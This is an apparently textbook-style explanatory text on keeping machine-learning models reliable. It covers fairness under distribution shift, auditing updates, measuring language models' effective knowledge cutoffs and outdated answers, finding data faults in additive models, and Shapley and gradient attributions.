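Other methods averaged past versions or shrank the latest parameters towards zero. The tasks included summarising news, sorting academic papers and identifying land use from satellite images. No method consistently beat the latest model. Shrinking the parameters helped with news text but not with the other tasks. For news summaries, the researchers also chose α using future data, which a real developer would not have. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so the last change in the parameters was a poor predictor of the next.

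Their explanation is that nobody can predict a change without some knowledge of what causes it. Malware may be an exception because its writers copy one another's methods. Bošanský and colleagues trained a program to learn how malware families had changed and to apply similar changes to current examples. Adding these altered examples to the training data increased the share of malware found by up to 10% in some cases, but the tests covered only families chosen because they changed a lot.

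### When one group's circumstances change faster

An old model can become unfair if P(Y given X) changes more for one group than for another. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people in each of two groups, A and B, and a model flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in each group. The disease then becomes three times as common in group B, while its signs stay the same.

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
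|---|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Ill people flagged | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy people flagged | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All people flagged | 17% | 17% | 31% |
| Flags that are correct | 47% | 47% | 77% |

The demographic parity gap has grown from zero to 14 points, but the equal opportunity gap is still zero. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) proved in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that the equal opportunity gap never changes in such cases, provided that the ill people and the healthy people in each group have the same features as before.

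That stability can hide a serious fault. The odds of illness in group B have risen from 10/90 to 30/70, a factor of about 3.9. If the model's scores used to be accurate, a member of group B with a score of 20% now has a 49% chance of being ill, while a member of group A with the same score still has a 20% chance. A doctor who treats everyone with a score above 30% would treat neither of them. The developer can find this fault by comparing scores with recent outcomes in each group.

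In the veterans' data, the gaps between groups changed, but not always in this simple pattern. Over time, Davis and colleagues' original pneumonia model wrongly flagged a growing share of patients without pneumonia. That share grew faster for Black patients than for white patients, which widened the gap. Under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption, it would have stayed constant in both groups, so the patients' features must have changed too. Updating the model improved results for both groups but did not close the new gap. The hospital-return model became less accurate, while the gap between Black and white patients stayed about the same.

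The results by sex depended on the measure. In all three original models, accuracy started 9 to 12.5 points higher for women than for men, and the gap widened. But the calibration gap in the pneumonia model narrowed, because calibration worsened for men and stayed about the same for women. Updating the model then improved calibration more for men, which widened that gap again. Men accounted for about 91% of the operations, so an update that fits the whole population will mostly fit men. Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and it did not establish why the gaps changed.

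Evidence from lending is weaker. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that the equal opportunity gap by race ranged from about 1 to 8 points across test years. The gap changed most in 2020 and 2021, but the researchers had simulated the recession in those years.

A developer can check whether updates have narrowed a gap between groups by keeping a copy of the original model and running both versions on the same new cases, which must not be used in the updates. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows that small samples can make this comparison misleading. In its example, the original model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, chance alone makes the original model appear to have a gap of about 2 points, because an audit that ignores which group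 is ahead counts every chance difference as a gap. The measured increase is therefore only about 3 points on average. Collecting more cases in each period can correct this, but averaging over more periods does not.

Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits with 1,250 cases per period. With one standard way of computing confidence intervals, only 81 audits produced a firm conclusion, and 3 of those were wrong. Another method produced 419 firm conclusions from the same data, but 43 were wrong, including 13 in which the gap was wrongly found to have shrunk. Even a real reduction may only mean that results got worse for the group that was ahead, so the developer should report each group's error rates alongside the gap.

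## Testing whether a language model gives out-of-date answers

Language models go out of date too, but a developer can't easily plot their errors over time, because users ask about almost anything and few report back on the answers. The training cutoff that a model's maker publishes is a poor guide to how current the model's answers are, so a developer can't safely trust answers about events before that date and look up only later ones.

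### Why the stated cutoff misleads

People keep writing about an event for years, so a model with a December cutoff has learned from three years of text about an election held three years earlier, but from only a few weeks of text about one held that November. The same is true of software. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites a study in which models wrote less accurate code for recently released versions of libraries, because the training data contained little about them.

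Old versions of a fact also outnumber new ones. Suppose a company's chief executive served for nine years and was replaced one year before the training cutoff. If websites published 1,000 pages a year naming the current chief executive, the training data would contain 9,000 pages with the old name and 1,000 with the new one. Unless the question indicates the later period, the model may still be more likely to give the old name.

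New collections of web text also contain old pages. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that attributed gaps between stated and effective cutoffs to such pages and to failures to remove duplicates. That work tested how well a model predicted versions of the same documents from different months, and took the best-predicted month as the effective cutoff. The method requires the model's word probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on many commercial models.

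Training also happens in stages, which a single published cutoff date can't fully describe. A developer may start with a large collection of text that ends in one year, add a smaller and newer one, and finish with sample answers written at another time. The sample answers can teach a model to decline questions about recent events even if it learned about those events in an earlier stage.

### Estimating the real boundary

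Pęzik and colleagues estimate the boundary from a model's answers alone. Their test has 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. There are about seven questions for each week of news. A language model drafted about 8,400 candidates from news reports, and the researchers kept only those whose answers they judged unpredictable before the event. Each tested model answers every question, and a second model scores the answers from 0 to 2.

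An algorithm then puts the scores in date order and looks for sudden drops. In its usual form, it divides the scores into segments so as to minimise

(sum of squared differences between each score and its segment's average) + (penalty × number of divisions)

Suppose a model averages 1.7 on 100 questions and 0.1 on the next 100. Splitting the scores between the two groups lowers the first term by 50 × 1.6² = 128, so the split is worthwhile if the penalty is less than 128. If the average fell by only 0.1, the split would lower the term by 0.5, so the penalty stops the algorithm from treating every small dip as a boundary.

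| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

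Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that double drops like this reflect separate training stages. But in their results, eleven of the models, from nine developers, had their first drop between February 19 and 26, 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same week. The questions may have become harder from that point, or developers' training data may include less of the later news. The date of the last drop varies much more between models, so it is better evidence of when a particular model's knowledge ends.

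A model may score worse on events after its training cutoff because those questions are harder, and a comparison with people can rule this out. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models' forecasts with those of people on the forecasting site Metaculus. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The models scored 0.11 on events before their cutoffs, which the researchers had told them to treat as unknown, and 0.24 on later events. People scored 0.23 and 0.24 on the same two sets, so the later questions were hardly more difficult. The models' scores also worsened at a different date for each model, September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

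The boundary also depends on the subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about American financial facts, such as the inflation rate in a given month. It excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing on figures from after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff, although it could answer news questions up to September 2023. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found no sharp boundary for medical guidelines. Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, starting with ones issued well before the cutoff. A developer therefore needs test questions on the subject that users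 will ask about.

Asking a model whether it knows a fact is no substitute for testing its answers. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of Qian and colleagues' financial facts but chose the option "I know this value" only 38% of the time. When it chose "I do not know this value", it still got 61% right. Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite error and kept reporting that it knew values for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing.

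### Expired facts, inventions and superseded advice

An out-of-date model can give three kinds of wrong answer: expired facts, which used to be true; inventions, which were never true; and superseded advice, which experts once endorsed but have since withdrawn or narrowed. Superseded advice can be the hardest to notice because, as *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model can support it with evidence that was valid under the earlier standards.

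*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) further distinguishes outdated answers by whether they were still correct at the model's training cutoff. Suppose that A coached a team until 2020, B until 2023 and C since then, and that someone asks a model with a 2022 cutoff who the coach is in 2026. If the model answers B, which was correct at the cutoff, it needs newer information. If it answers A, the answer was already out of date at the cutoff. The training data may well have included B's name, but too rarely to displace A's. If the model names D, who never had the job, it has probably invented the answer, although the records used to check it may be incomplete.

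The wording of a question can change the kind of answer a model gives. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked small models about 18 recurring facts, using three phrasings for each, and sorted the responses into current answers, real but older answers, invented answers and refusals. The answers did not consistently match any one year, so a single phrasing is a weak test.

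### Looking for outdated facts inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a program could use a model's internal calculations to flag outdated facts. They used six small open models with at most 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Each model answered 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. Dated records from the public database Wikidata showed whether each fact had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026.

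As a model begins its answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in one layer's list by a weight and adds the results, to predict whether the fact had changed. They tested the probe on facts that were not used to train it. They also restricted the main test to years after the cutoff, because a question about a later year is more likely to concern a changed fact. The probe's AUC, the measure used earlier for proxy features, was between 0.80 and 0.93 across the six models. Without that restriction it was between 0.94 and 0.98, so the probe had been relying partly on the year.

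Established methods that look for signs of uncertainty or error averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. Models often repeat an expired fact with as much confidence as a current one. A simple formula that uses no information from the model did better:

estimated chance of change = 1 − e^(−ρ × t)

Here ρ is the number of times per year the position changed hands before the cutoff, and t is the number of years since the cutoff. For a post that changes every four years, the estimate two years after the cutoff is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. On facts with at least one earlier change, this formula scored 0.71 and the probe scored 0.91. If a developer could look up only a fifth of the answers, the probe would catch 63% of the outdated ones and the formula 49%.

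Elbadry and colleagues did not establish how a model could carry a signal about a change that happened after its training. They gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs, and the model with the earlier cutoff almost always had the higher score. This suggests that the signal depends on what each model learned. But each model had its own probe, trained with its own labels, so the probes may account for part of the difference.

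These results are weak evidence of how often larger models give outdated answers. In Qian and colleagues' test, two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters scored 36% and 37%, not far above the 27% expected from guessing, while GPT-5 scored 76%. The detection method might work better on larger models, because the probe did best on facts that often appeared with dates in a large collection of training text, and larger models usually retain more such facts. Elbadry and colleagues leave testing this to future work. The probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, which most users of commercial models don't have.

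### Outdated medical and programming advice

In 2024, the European Association of Urology's guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer. The 2025 edition dropped the drug after its American approval for that cancer was withdrawn. A model trained on text up to 2024 would have learned the recommendation and the evidence for it, but not the reversal.

Guan and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about such changes. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two invented ones that were never correct, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and an invented one 3%. If it had chosen among the three wrong recommendations at random, about a third of its wrong choices would have been outdated, but over four fifths were. The invented options may have been less plausible,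 which could explain some of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B chose the outdated recommendation 25% of the time.

The maintainers of a programming library sometimes withdraw a function and tell users to call another. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries, including 45 functions that the maintainers had removed or marked for removal. SciPy, for example, dropped its histogram function in favour of NumPy's. The researchers told 11 older models about each change and asked for code that used the replacement.

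| Model and information given | Used the replacement, out of 45 | Of those, code that ran |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, short description | 7 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-13B, full documentation | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini, short description | 40 | 25 |
| GPT-4o mini, full documentation | 45 | 40 |

Functions that kept their name but took different inputs caused more trouble. Of the programs that reflected the change, only 58% ran, on average across the models, even with full documentation. Such a change is easy to miss because most of the old code is still right. All 11 models learned from text written before 2024, so newer ones may do better.

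The newest function isn't always the right one, because the user may have installed an older version of the library that lacks it. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that failed a task of this kind, involving the PyTorch library, even with internet search.

### Giving the model current documents

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the user's question. Retrieval can fail because the search finds an old document or because the model doesn't make full use of a current one.

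*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested the first problem with 1,709 changes to medical guidelines. The researchers gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant text of the new guideline, then asked for an updated recommendation. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but included every part of it in only 77.9%. An incomplete answer might leave out a condition on who should get the treatment, or how strongly the guideline recommends it.

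An incomplete update isn't always wrong, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. But when two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, they judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically wrong. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new guideline reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% but hardly changed the share of complete updates.

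Search can also introduce errors. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of research tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points, and the other lowered it by about 3. In one failed case, the tools found the right guideline but also other documents that may have contradicted it.

### When old documents override correct answers

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested the second problem with 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies. The researchers first asked the model about each reversal without giving it any documents. They then repeated the questions it had answered correctly, adding a passage based on an outdated official source.

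In the medical questions, the old passage overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% from Qwen2.5 7B. When the instructions also told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with what they had learned in training, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The lower figures better measure the danger of the old documents themselves, since a model that follows an explicit instruction is doing what the developer asked. But many developers give such instructions to stop models from relying on memory. GPT-5.5 also abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after receiving one outdated document.

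Putting dates on documents did not reliably lead the models to the current answer. For 50 of the reversals, the researchers kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The models seldom switched to the current answer when that date fell after the reversal. But when the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

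A developer who maintains a document collection should record both when each document was published and when it stopped applying. Ranking newer documents higher also helps, but less. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

### When the answer key is out of date

A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can be too old to detect outdated answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five popular benchmarks against information from the web in July 2025. One still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. For questions whose answers can change over time, 24% to 64% of the benchmarks' answers no longer matched the facts the researchers found.

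Some of those mismatches are probably mistakes by the automated search, which was about 90% accurate in a manual check. Age alone doesn't explain the range, because the benchmarks with the highest and lowest figures both came out in 2019.

If a test uses an outdated answer key, a model with more current knowledge can score lower than an older one. Suppose that 30 of the 100 answers in the key are out of date. An older model gives the outdated answer to all 30 of those questions and the right answer to 60 of the other 70, so it scores 90 although only 60 of its answers are true today. A newer model gives the current answer to all 30 and the right answer to 65 of the others, so it scores 65 although 95 of its answers are true. When Jiang and colleagues tested eight models, the key marked a current answer wrong in 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions.

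One of the benchmarks, BoolQ, supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5 7B's answers matched current facts 2.7 points more often than they matched the benchmark's answer key. With the passages, they matched the key 12.2 points more often than they matched current facts. A developer who used the key to judge the passages would have concluded that they helped.

### A test that a developer can run

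The developer collects questions on the system's subject whose answers have changed, and records every past answer, the current one and the date of each change. Some changes should fall before the model's stated training cutoff and some after it. The set should also include questions whose answers have not changed, because a model that treats every answer as outdated would otherwise score well. A person checks every current answer against an official source on the day of the test.

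The developer then asks the model each question in more than one phrasing and under three conditions: without documents, with the correct current document, and with whatever the system's own search finds. The developer classifies each response as current, out of date, invented or refused. When a question asks for advice, the developer also checks whether the answer includes every condition in the new guidance. With 100 questions, if the share of responses in a category is near 50%, its margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

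| Without documents | With the current document | With the system's own search | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | Current | Current | The model is out of date, but search makes up for it |
| Expired | Current | Expired | The search finds old documents or none |
| Expired | Expired | Expired | The model doesn't use the document, so try other instructions or another model |
| Current | Current | Expired | Old documents override what the model knows |
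| Invented | Current | Invented | The search misses the relevant document |

If the last column shows expired answers, the developer should read the passages that the search returned. An old passage suggests that the fault is in the document collection. If the passage is current, either the model failed to use it or another passage contradicted it.

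## Finding data faults by reading a transparent model

The tests described so far look for faults that a developer already suspects. If a model is simple enough to read, the developer can also read everything it learned and look for parts that make no sense. This sometimes exposes faults in the training data that nobody thought to test for.

### One curve per input

A generalized additive model scores each input separately and adds up the scores. For inputs x₁ to xₚ, the total score is

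s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a baseline and each f is a learned curve, such as one that gives a score for every age. For a yes-or-no prediction, the model converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a model predicts whether patients with pneumonia will die. Its baseline score is −2.1, which alone means a risk of 10.9%. For an 86-year-old with asthma, the age curve adds 0.35, the asthma curve subtracts 0.2 and the other curves add nothing. The total is −1.95, a risk of 12.5%. Without asthma, the same patient's risk would be 14.8%. A developer can draw each curve and check whether its shape is plausible. Some versions also score pairs of inputs, and developers can draw those scores as heat maps.

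Statisticians originally used smooth curves. A newer version, the explainable boosting machine, builds each curve from small decision trees, which are short series of questions such as whether the patient is over 67. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes the training steps. The program first gives every case the same baseline score. It then fits a tree to the remaining errors using only the first input, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output, such as a hundredth, to the model. It does the same with each of the other inputs in turn, and repeats the whole cycle for up to several thousand rounds. The sum of all the trees for one input is that input's curve. Because the curve moves in steps, it can follow a sudden jump in the data that a smooth curve would blur. Developers usually repeat the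 training on random resamples of the data. If the resulting curves differ widely at some point, the detail there may rest on too few cases.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the models produced readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

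The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk without that care. Suppose 10% of other patients die, and 20% of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary treatment but only 8% do in intensive care. A model trained on the records will correctly predict 8% and rank asthmatic patients as safer than the rest. A hospital that followed the model would send them home, where their risk would be 20% or more.

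Death after treatment was therefore a proxy label for the risk before treatment. As with the cost labels in the care programme, collecting more records from the same hospitals or testing the model on held-out records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received the same care.

Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, but a network has no single curve for asthma that anyone can inspect. They could fix that pattern, for instance by leaving asthmatic patients out of the training data, but they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy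 lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model was no less accurate on these records. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that the odds of death were reduced by more than 30% for chest pain, 20% for asthma and 18% for chronic lung disease. Early, aggressive care may explain all three reductions, but for chest pain and lung disease this is only a suspicion.

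### Missing readings filled with the average

Curves can also reveal what someone did to the data before training. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained additive models to predict deaths among 24,508 intensive-care patients. One input was the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The risk of death generally fell as the ratio rose, but the curve had a sharp dip at 332.

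The dip came from missing data rather than from anything about lungs. Doctors often don't measure the ratio in patients who seem to be breathing well, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Many fairly healthy patients therefore had the same reading as a smaller number of patients at higher risk.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found the dip in the same collection of records, although they give the average as 323.6. They report that 60% of patients had no reading. Suppose 5% of 6,000 patients without a reading die, as do 20% of 100 patients with a real reading near the average. Once the missing readings are replaced with the average, the death rate at that value is (300 + 20)/6,100, or 5.2%. A model that predicts 5.2% will be accurate for nearly everyone at that value, but will estimate the risk for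 the 100 patients with real readings at about a quarter of its true level.

More advanced ways of filling in missing readings can make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate each one from the patient's other measurements. Both gave healthy patients ratios that were too low, which reduced the predicted risk for sick patients over a much wider range of values.

Chen and colleagues also wrote a program that checks each curve for an unusual spike at the input's average. It flagged 4 of 13 inputs, including one whose spike the researchers had missed by eye. Without such a program, someone has to notice the fault in the curve. A later section describes how researchers tested whether data scientists do.

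### Treatment thresholds

The curve for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, had dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively once their pressure passes one of these values, so patients just above it do better than those just below. If so, this is the same problem as with asthma, except that these patients got more care because of their blood pressure.

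The dips alone are weak evidence for this. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, but tree-based models trained on them still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. A developer who finds a jump at a round number should check it against treatment records.

Lengerich and colleagues used a transparent model to study 76,540 intensive care stays at one hospital. The risk of death rose as blood sodium went above the healthy range but began to fall at 150 milliequivalents per litre, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The use of water and electrolyte replacement rose at about the point where the risk began to fall. For creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, the risk peaked between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, and the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. Treatment is therefore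 a plausible explanation for the falls in risk, though Lengerich and colleagues say only prospective studies could establish the cause. If a hospital used such a model to allocate care, it might take treatment away from the patients who benefit most.

### An input missing from earthquake data

Hsiao and colleagues found a different fault in data on the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. They trained a model to predict where the ground would slide sideways, as it had at 3,055 of 7,291 sites. In the model, groundwater less than 0.7 metres below the surface made sliding less likely. Shallow groundwater should make sliding more likely, because more of the soil is waterlogged.

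Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and the ground had slid at two of them. At the overall landslide rate, it would have slid at about nine sites, so the difference is probably not due to chance alone, although neighbouring sites may not be independent. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that something absent from the data, such as soil type, protected these sites. Adding more sites with the same kind of soil wouldn't correct the curve.

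### What editing a curve can and cannot repair

A developer can change one curve without retraining the model. Wang, Kale and colleagues built a tool for this called GAM Changer, which they describe in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, replace it with a straight line, make it rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect. A physician on the team used the tool on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, and removed a peak in risk at a body temperature of 96°F because there was no medical reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F.

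The team also deleted the effect of asthma from a pneumonia model. This would raise the predicted risk for the 86-year-old in the example above from 12.5% to 14.8%. The true risk without intensive care may be higher still, but the records contain little evidence of it because asthmatic patients usually got that care. Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining could be less effective than deleting its effect, because the new model might attribute that effect to related inputs such as wheezing. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggest adding an input instead, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. A retrained model might then separate the effect of asthma from that of care.

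Editing works well when the faulty part of a curve contains no real cases. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, a code for "normal or not measured", and nobody has a recorded rate between 38 and 125. With no data in that range, the model scored normal heart rates at +0.22 and a rate of 0 at −0.04. A developer can lower the score for the whole range to −0.04. Editing fails for the P/F ratio, because healthy patients with filled-in readings and sick patients with real ones share the same point on the curve, so any single score will be wrong for one of the two groups. The developer has to give missing readings their own code in the data, such as −1, and retrain the model.

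An edit can also remove useful information. Hsiao and colleagues replaced their model's curves for groundwater, shaking and distance from a river with physically plausible ones, and adjusted the matching pairs. Accuracy on test sites fell from 80% to 75%, and false alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of sites. In the original curves, shaking and groundwater may have served as clues to the missing soil type. Those clues might not work in another city, which would justify the edit, but Hsiao and colleagues tested both models only on Christchurch.

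Test scores are a poor guide to such edits. Held-out patients from the same hospitals received the same care as those in the training data, so a sensible change to the asthma curve may lower the model's score. A developer should at least check whom an edit affects. For example, when Wang and colleagues raised the predicted risk for pneumonia patients over 100, the change disproportionately affected women. One of seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model warned that people could use it to add any relationship they wanted.

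### Equally accurate models can disagree

Chang and colleagues trained several additive models to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants. A standard explainable boosting machine, which takes the inputs in turn, learned a clear effect of race. A "greedy" version, which always picks the input that reduces the error most, learned almost no effect of race. The two models performed almost equally well, with AUC scores of 0.743 and 0.745. A developer who read only the greedy model might conclude that the data contained no racial bias.

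The greedy model had probably captured the effect of race through correlated inputs, much as a model does when a developer deletes the protected attribute. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend the standard model for finding bias. The greedy model also did worse for some small groups. On income data, its loss was 5% higher overall than the standard model's, but 19% higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people.

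Correlated inputs make any single curve hard to interpret. Suppose that two inputs are identical throughout the training data and that the outcome always equals their shared value. All of these models then fit perfectly:

| Model | Apparent effect of x₂ | Prediction if x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | None | 2 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | Raises the outcome | 1.5 |
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | Strongly lowers the outcome | 6 |

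The training data give no reason to prefer one of these models over another, but their predictions will differ if the inputs stop varying together in use. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, reduced the problem by penalising correlation between the curves during training. This discourages models in which large effects cancel out, usually with little loss of accuracy. If two inputs are identical, however, the choice of which one the model assigns the effect to is still arbitrary. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, also found that curves could remain dependent in more complicated ways despite the penalty. They favour showing experts several good models instead of one. An odd shape that appears in all of them is less likely to be an accident of how one model divided the effect between inputs.

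Additive models also need inputs that are meaningful on their own. An age of 86 means the same thing for every patient, but the top left pixel of a photograph may show sky in one picture and hair in the next, so a developer learns nothing from a curve for its brightness. An additive model can score each word in a text separately, but those scores don't reflect word order or most of the context.

Even when its inputs are meaningful, a model can be too big to read. Caruana and colleagues trained one with 3,956 inputs to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms, out of more than 4,000, that added most to the patient's risk. A doctor could use such a list to question one prediction, but would not see a fault in any of the other terms.

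## Finding misleading signals with feature attributions

Developers often use feature attribution on models that are too complex to inspect directly, such as networks that classify photographs. This method scores each part of an input by how much that part affected the model's output. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. If an X-ray's heat map is brightest at a hospital's logo, the logo may be a spurious signal, and the developer can investigate it.

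### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In machine learning, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. For example, a model might estimate the chance of pneumonia from an X-ray that shows a shadow on the lung and a metal tag used by one hospital.

| Features present | Model's output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
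| Hospital tag only | 0.5 |
| Lung shadow only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Adding the tag first raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.3. Adding it after the shadow raises the output from 0.3 to 0.8, a contribution of 0.5. The tag's Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The shadow contributes 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the total rise of 0.6.

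With more features, the calculation averages each feature's contribution over every possible order. Twenty features have over a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

By these attribution values, the tag accounts for twice as much of this patient's score as the shadow does, but the values don't show that the tag is a fault. To establish that, the developer has to know that a tag has no bearing on a patient's lungs and check whether the tag goes with pneumonia in the training data, so a high attribution is a reason to run another test.

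The scores also depend on what value replaces an "absent" feature, because the model needs a value for every input. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe drawbacks to both of the usual solutions. One is to use values from other cases, whether or not they fit the remaining features. This can create impossible cases, such as a ten-year-old with twenty years of work experience, for which the model's output may be arbitrary. They cite researchers who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved fairly on the impossible ones, so that the scores hid the discrimination.

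Other methods replace a removed feature's value only with values that fit the remaining features. These methods can give credit to a feature the model never uses because it is correlated with one the model does use. An auditor looking for proxy features may want that, but the score isn't proof that the model uses the feature.

Duplicate features cause a further problem. Suppose every X-ray with the tag also has a printed label, so either one identifies the hospital. Under the second approach, the tag and the label get 0.18 each and the shadow gets 0.23. The shadow now ranks first, although the model gives every patient the same output as before. Adding up the scores of features that carry the same information avoids this mistake, and here it gives the two hospital markers a combined score of 0.37.

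### Gradients and concepts

Computing Shapley values for every pixel takes a long time, so many methods for images use gradients instead. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. The following formula produces the outputs in the table if each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent:

output = 0.2 + 0.3 × tag + 0.1 × shadow + 0.2 × tag × shadow

When both features are present, the gradient is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for the tag and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 for the shadow. The simplest method multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives scores of 0.5 and 0.3. The scores add up to 0.8, more than the 0.6 they are meant to explain.

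Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, then multiplying the average by the difference between the two inputs. As both features rise together from 0 to 1, the tag's gradient rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the shadow's from 0.1 to 0.3. The averages are 0.4 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley values in this example, though the two methods often disagree. GradientSHAP uses gradients at random points between the input and a set of reference inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network, dividing the output among the parts of each layer until it reaches the pixels.

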